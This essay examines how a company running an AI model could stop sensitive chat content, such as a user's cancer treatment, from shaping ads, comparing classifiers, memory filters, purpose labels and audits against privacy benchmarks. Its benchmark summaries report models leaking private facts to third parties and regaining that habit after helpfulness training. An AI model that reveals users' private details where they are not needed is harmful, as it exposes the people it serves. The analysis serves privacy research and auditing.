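When someone gives a company permission to use her conversations, she can't sort the messages she will write months later. A company that wants to avoid using some of those messages for advertising has to sort them as they arrive, and it needs software to do this because people couldn't sort millions of chats a day.

Suppose a man asks an assistant to plan a three-day walk in Wales, with flat paths and quiet places to stay, and later explains that he is halfway through chemotherapy. The assistant needs all of this information to plan a walk he can finish, but the ad selection system needs much less of it to offer him a guesthouse.

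### From a message to a permitted signal

A company could combine a language model with a written rule in three steps:

1. **Describe the flow.** The subject is the man, the sender is the company as his adviser, and the recipient is the ad selection system. The transmission principle is "in return for advertising revenue", subject to his settings. The types of information are a walking holiday, a region, a wish for flat paths and treatment for cancer.
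2. **Compare it with a norm.** The norm might let leisure activities and regions influence ads in the current chat, forbid anything about health, and refuse any type of information it does not mention.
3. **Allow, block or coarsen.** The holiday and the region pass, and the cancer treatment does not. A wish for flat paths hints at poor health, so the software reduces it to "walking".

The ad selection system would then receive only "walking holidays, Wales". A guesthouse could still advertise to the user, but a seller of unproven cancer remedies could not use his illness to target him.

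The company's software can already identify the sender, the recipient and the user's settings, so the model only has to determine whom the information is about and what type it is. The company could also have the model judge whether the whole flow is appropriate, but there is good evidence against doing so.

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom et al., 2026) studied a similar choice for an imaginary clinic. It paired each of 105 synthetic documents with each of 24 people who might ask to see it, giving 2,520 possible requests. A human author labelled each document with its sensitivity and the roles that could see it, and simple software applied those labels without error. Six language models, one in two configurations, then wrote the labels instead. With their labels, the software wrongly granted 9 to 64 requests and wrongly refused 26 to 100, depending on the configuration.

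The models chose the right level of sensitivity for 78 to 86% of the documents. They were much worse at listing who could see each document, and one model's list matched the author's for only 23% of them. All the wrongly granted requests came from mistakes in the models' lists. When the models labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 decisions changed.

A single author wrote the clinic's policy, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with it. The instability is a problem either way. Thornton and colleagues also argue that a more capable model would not help, because the text of a document does not contain the clinic's decision about who may read it. The man's message likewise does not establish whether a company may use it for advertising. Somebody accountable has to decide that and write it down. This should be easier for advertising than for a clinic,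 because there is only one recipient.

### Four places to enforce a limit

| Where the company acts | What it does | Kind of rule | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier before ad placement | Decides whether an ad may appear in the chat | Placement rule | The chat can still influence later ads |
| Filter on memory | Keeps some facts out of stored notes | Use rule, for later chats only | The current chat and saved transcripts |
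| Purpose labels on stored data | Block any use that the label does not allow | Use rule | Data with a wrong or missing label |
| Separate ad selection system | Receives a category from a fixed list, never the text | Use rule | Categories that act as proxies |

**A classifier that runs before an ad is placed** is the easiest to add, and OpenAI must already have something like it. Zhang and colleagues describe ranking ads and presenting them as separate stages. If the classifier acts only at the presentation stage, it can hide an ad, but the system will already have used the conversation to rank it.

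**A filter on memory** would stop the assistant from saving a note that the man has cancer. The filter needs a list of what to leave out, and *What should AI forget?* (2026) offers a broad one that covers job searches and conflict at work, as well as "emotionally vulnerable" disclosures such as loneliness, guilt and shame, which European data protection law does not list. The drawback is that if the man asks next week what he can safely eat, the assistant will not know about the chemotherapy unless he mentions it again.

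**Purpose labels** can let an assistant remember a user's illness while preventing the ad system from using that information. In an engineering post, Meta (2025) described such a system, Policy Zones, which checks tens of millions of data flows a day. Engineers attach a label, such as "messaging data", where data enter the company's systems. Anything derived from those data, including a machine-learning model trained on them, must carry restrictions at least as strict. The software blocks a query if the label does not allow the query's purpose. According to InfoQ (2026), it can also log a forbidden flow or send it by an approved route.

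Meta's main difficulty was that labels spread too far. If a query used restricted data only incidentally, all of its output would be restricted too. Meta therefore lets engineers stop the spread when the data are no longer sensitive, and it controls who may remove a label. These exceptions could weaken a strict rule without anyone noticing.

Policy Zones is evidence that a large company can enforce limits on how data is used. But the system enforces whatever purposes Meta chooses, and Meta has chosen to allow ads based on most AI chats. The messaging label depends on where the data came from, so no model has to interpret the data. A company could likewise label every conversation "for answers only". But if it wants to use chats about hiking and exclude sensitive ones, such as chats about illness, a model must tell them apart, and any wrong label will stay with the data.

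**A separate ad selection system** would know only that somebody is interested in walking holidays in Wales. By contrast, *LERA* (2026) proposes a design in which software narrows the ads to a shortlist and a language model then ranks them by how well they suit the conversation. This should produce better matches, but it would be hard to tell which of the man's sentences had moved an ad up the list. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* adds that advertisers who bid on individual queries may gain access to sensitive prompts. Bidding on categories would avoid this.

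Zaman and Garimella found that routine questions can reveal personal information. A long series of categories from one person's chats can do the same, so the separate system can reliably enforce a use rule only if it cannot link those categories over time.

### How well models follow contextual norms

Early tests measured whether models could recognise an improper disclosure. In ConfAIde, GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time. PrivacyLens found that models could often state a norm and then break it when using tools. CI-Bench tested models on 44,000 synthetic dialogues and emails. The models in those tests are now several generations old.

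*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests how models use remembered facts about a person. The researchers invented ten people, with an average of 147 remembered facts each, and asked models to write messages for them, for example to a landlord or a loan officer. A fact could be necessary in one message and improper in another. GPT-5 labelled facts as necessary or improper for each message while playing three kinds of people, from very private to unconcerned about privacy, and the researchers used only the labels on which all three agreed.

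A fact counted as a violation if a model revealed it where it should not have in any of five attempts at each task. Violations ranged from 14.8% of facts for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o had the lowest rate partly because it included only 44% of the facts its messages needed. Asking models to be careful about privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing.

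The errors also added up. GPT-5 improperly revealed 0.1% of facts after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% when the researchers ran each of the 40 tasks five times. If a model has probability *p* of revealing a fact in each chat, the probability that it reveals the fact at least once in *n* chats is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per chat, that is 33% over 40 chats. A low error rate per conversation may therefore still be too high for somebody who uses an assistant every day.

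GPT-5 was better at choosing which subject to share than which details within it. When it wrote to a financial aid office, it shared 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14.3% of the financial facts the office didn't need. A filter that makes information less specific also has to distinguish between necessary and unnecessary details. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that the benchmark's public version is missing many of its labels, and that some memories make little sense without the others.

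In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), Tamber, Puri and colleagues asked 599 annotators to compare pairs of responses by AI agents and say whether each leaked sensitive information or omitted something useful. GPT-5.5 had the lowest leak rate, 14.5%, when its instructions stressed privacy. It neither leaked sensitive information nor omitted anything useful in 70.7% of scenarios. The researchers had kept only scenarios in which a test agent leaked, so the leak rates are probably much higher than in everyday use. In *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues), which simulates office tasks, violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%.

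### Training and steering

In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan et al. (2025) trained models on about 700 synthetic examples using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from their scores. Each answer's score was the share of required details it included minus the share of forbidden details it included. An answer with three of four required details and one of five forbidden ones would score 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. The models also improved on PrivacyLens, a benchmark not used in training.

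Tamber and colleagues object that this score only checks whether certain strings appear, so they gave a model the annotators' comments and had it score the answers. The table gives their results for a small model, Qwen3-8B, with GPT-5.5 for comparison. None of the models had special instructions about privacy.

| Model | Leaks | Omits something useful | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
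| Trained with the score of Lan et al. | 42.9% | 54.2% | 25.7% |
| Trained with annotators' comments | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |

Both methods greatly reduced leaks but increased omissions. *It Takes Two* (2026) addresses this trade-off by having one model act as two teachers, one that favours including what the task needs and another that favours withholding the rest. The model then learns to give answers that both teachers rate as likely. Small models trained this way balanced these two aims better than models trained by the method of Lan et al. The advantage also held in tests with AI agents and with accumulated private information.

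The paper also gives a precise definition of success. Forbidden information should make no difference, so a model's answers should have the same probabilities whether or not it has seen that information. The definition adapts well to advertising:

P(ad | ordinary details, sensitive details) = P(ad | ordinary details)

The man planning his walk should be exactly as likely to see each ad as if he had never mentioned chemotherapy. The equation does not rule out proxies such as his wish for flat paths, which counts as an ordinary detail unless the norm restricts it too.

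Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, looked for norms inside four models. They trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, to tell proper information flows from improper ones. The probe was almost perfect on the researchers' own examples and scored up to 0.84 on ConfAIde, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, leaked private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios, apparently representing the norm without acting on it.

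The researchers then steered the models by adjusting that activity while the models generated text. They found separate directions for the type of information, the recipient and the transmission principle. Steering along all three reduced the leaks to 5%, but steering along only one increased them. The models were small and older, and the scenarios came from templates, so the figures are weak evidence about today's leading assistants. To help enforce limits, a company could read a signal inside its model as an extra check on what the model says.

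Such gains may not last. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that further training for helpfulness can lead a model to volunteer private details again, for instance by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### What the tests leave out

In nearly all this research, a model writes to someone outside the conversation and the researchers count the facts it reveals. *Capable but Careless* (2026) extends the approach to agents that work across several applications, but still concerns what the agent discloses to others.

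In an assistant company's own advertising, a second program can read a user's messages to choose an ad, even if the model that answers the user reveals nothing to anyone. Training the model not to disclose information does not restrict that second program. Benchmarks that check a model's responses for improper disclosures do not measure whether the provider's ad selection system ignores the information it should, because a failure there would not appear in the responses.

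The results are still relevant to the parts of the design that use a model, because they suggest that models can usually recognise a sensitive subject but are less reliable about details and may give a different decision when given the same text again. That is a reason to use models only to describe a conversation, and then apply a written rule to the description to determine how the conversation may be used.

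### Have researchers reduced the theory too far?

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine works that apply contextual integrity to language models, including the three early tests. All nine used a stand-in for norms, such as a statute or a survey, and none examined whether the norms were legitimate. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that most of the research reduces the theory to one of three simpler ideas: detecting leaks of sensitive facts, data minimisation (sharing only what a task requires), or compliance with a law such as HIPAA. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also takes the legal approach, using reinforcement learning to train models for privacy and safety compliance.

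The criticism is right about the theory, because a flow can be lawful or popular and still violate a norm. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also found weaknesses in the experiments. None of the nine checked whether rewording a question changed a model's answer, or whether the model favoured whichever option came first.

Researchers could reply in several ways. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu themselves say that the earlier work is not obsolete, and that parts of the framework can be useful if nobody presents them as more than that. Thornton and colleagues assume that an authority supplies the norm, and treat its quality as a separate question. This is sensible, provided someone also assesses the norm's quality. Tamber and colleagues go further and argue that human judgement partly defines what a violation is. But their annotators agreed about leaks only 78.4% of the time, and a majority of annotators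 is the kind of stand-in that the critics reject.

Reducing contextual integrity to data minimisation does less harm in advertising than elsewhere. A doctor who receives too little information may give bad treatment, so withholding information can violate a norm as much as sharing it. If an ad selection system receives too little, it shows a less relevant ad. The exception is when a user asks for paid listings, because the system then needs to know what she is looking for.

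Ganesh and colleagues support part of the criticism with a review of 31 papers on protecting what people type into language models. More than three quarters of the papers proposed methods meant for general use, as were all 11 publicly available tools they found. They recommend designing and testing protections for particular applications. A filter in front of an ad system fits that advice fairly well because it has one recipient and one purpose, though the chats it filters can be about anything.

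### A hundred million chats

Suppose a company handles 100 million chats, 3% of them sensitive. Its classifier detects 95% of the sensitive chats and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. These hypothetical rates would compare well with the results above.

| | Sensitive chats | Ordinary chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 2,850,000 | 1,940,000 | 4,790,000 |
| Passed to the ad system | 150,000 | 95,060,000 | 95,210,000 |

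The classifier misses 150,000 sensitive chats and blocks 1.94 million ordinary ones. Two in five of the chats it blocks are ordinary. Blocking an ordinary chat doesn't hurt the user, and the company loses at most the revenue from one ad. It can recover part of that revenue by showing an ad that isn't based on the conversation.

The misses matter more, and they accumulate. Someone who has ten sensitive chats in a year has a 40% chance that at least one is missed, if misses are independent. In practice they may cluster. A model could miss every chat from a person who always writes about his illness indirectly, but catch the chats of someone who names it.

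The company can tune the classifier to catch more sensitive chats. If it detected 99% of them while flagging 8% of ordinary ones, it would miss only 30,000 but block 7.76 million ordinary chats. The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. If a wrongly blocked chat costs *R* and a missed one costs *H*, the company should block any chat whose probability of being sensitive is above *R*/(*R* + *H*). If an ad is worth 2 cents and the harm is $1, the threshold is about 2%. A company that counts only its own risk of complaints, and values that at 2 cents too, would block only chats above 50%, even if it used the same model and reported the same accuracy tests.

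### Unclear chats and late disclosures

Even a capable model can't always tell whether a chat is sensitive. "What are the first signs of liver failure?" could come from a nurse, a novelist or a man who drinks too much. An assistant might reasonably ask why the user wants to know, because the answer affects its advice, but choosing an ad is a poor reason to ask someone whether he is ill. The company could instead treat every unclear chat as sensitive and send the ad system "general knowledge" or nothing, since it loses so little by using a broader label.

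A message can also become sensitive after the ad system has received signals from it. The man planning his walk mentioned chemotherapy only in his twelfth message, by which time the system may have received signals from the previous eleven. A classifier that checks each message separately will catch the twelfth but may miss that his interest in flat paths now hints at his health too. To catch both, it needs to reread the whole conversation after every message, which takes more computation.

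The company's next options depend on whether it has stored anything. If it targets ads using only the current chat and stores nothing, it can stop showing ads for the rest of the conversation. If it keeps a profile, it has to find and remove everything it derived from the earlier messages. Labels that follow data through the company's systems would make this possible, but they cannot undo a click the user has already made on an ad. Alternatively, the company could wait until a conversation has been quiet for a day, then classify it once as a whole before storing any signals from it. The delay would have little effect on profile-based ads, because they appear in later chats anyway.

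### Who sets the norm?

The company that runs the assistant is the obvious candidate to enforce these limits, because it knows its systems and can change a rule quickly. But it also earns money from every conversation the limits don't cover. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* notes that Google's advertising revenue exceeded $260 billion in 2024, which gives an idea of how much money is at stake.

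The simplest way for a company to benefit is to define "sensitive" narrowly. If the company in the example decided that questions about debt no longer counted as sensitive, and the sensitive share fell from 3% to 2%, a million chats would become available to advertisers. The classifier could still detect 95% of the remaining sensitive chats, so its published accuracy would not change. There is no direct evidence that a company has narrowed a definition for this reason. OpenAI stopped excluding whole regulated subjects two months after its ads began, but it had a reasonable case for doing so.

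Legislators have no financial stake in the limits, but they write laws slowly and in general terms. Users could set their own stricter limits, but few people change their settings. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu favour deliberation among academic researchers, governments and industry, which would at least include people who do not profit from the decision.

The people most exposed to harm may notice risks that experts miss. Besides unwanted inferences, the queer participants in the workshop run by Pranav and colleagues worried that ads could steer people towards hostile communities and away from supportive ones, and that political advertisers could use the same profiles to spread tailored disinformation. A list of forbidden topics that covered only health and money would not address either risk.

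### What an outside audit would need

An auditor would need the norm, with dated records of every change to it. Otherwise, narrowing the norm would look like better performance. The auditor would also need the threshold at which the classifier blocks a chat, and the company's reasons for choosing it.

Next, records should show which categories the ad selection system received, what labels were on the data behind them, and who removed any label and why. A company with a system like Policy Zones already produces much of this information.

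The most direct test would be to replay conversations. The auditor would repeatedly submit the request for a walk in Wales, with and without the sentence about chemotherapy, and compare the ads. Under a use rule that covers health, the two sets should differ only by chance. The test needs many runs. If ads for health products rose from 4% to 6%, a thousand runs of each version would barely distinguish the change from chance, while five thousand would leave little doubt. To test profile-based targeting, the auditor would put the sentence in an earlier conversation. Outsiders can try a version of this with simulated accounts, but an auditor with access to the ad system could run it far faster and inspect the ranking as well as the winning ad.

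Replays use invented chats, so they cannot show how many sensitive real ones the classifier misses. Measuring those misses requires someone to read chats that the classifier passed. In the example, only about one in 635 of those is sensitive, so finding 100 mistakes would mean reading roughly 63,500 conversations, nearly all of them ordinary chats that users did not write for an auditor to read. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which concerns classifiers for psychological risk, recommends testing on synthetic and public conversations instead, but warns that a classifier's probabilities may not hold for real traffic. One compromise is to run those tests routinely and ask a small group of users to donate their chats for review, though people who volunteer may not be typical.

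Models could do some of the reading if people have shown them what to look for. Tamber and colleagues compared four leading models as judges of leaks. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.47 on their own and 0.71 when they could see human annotations of similar responses. An auditor should avoid relying on the company's own model as the judge, since it could miss the same things as the classifier.

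Audits would need to be repeated, because a company may retrain its classifier or assistant many times a year, and *Privacy Collapse* shows that an apparently harmless update can undo earlier gains. The replay test requires few enough resources to run after each update, before the new version reaches users.
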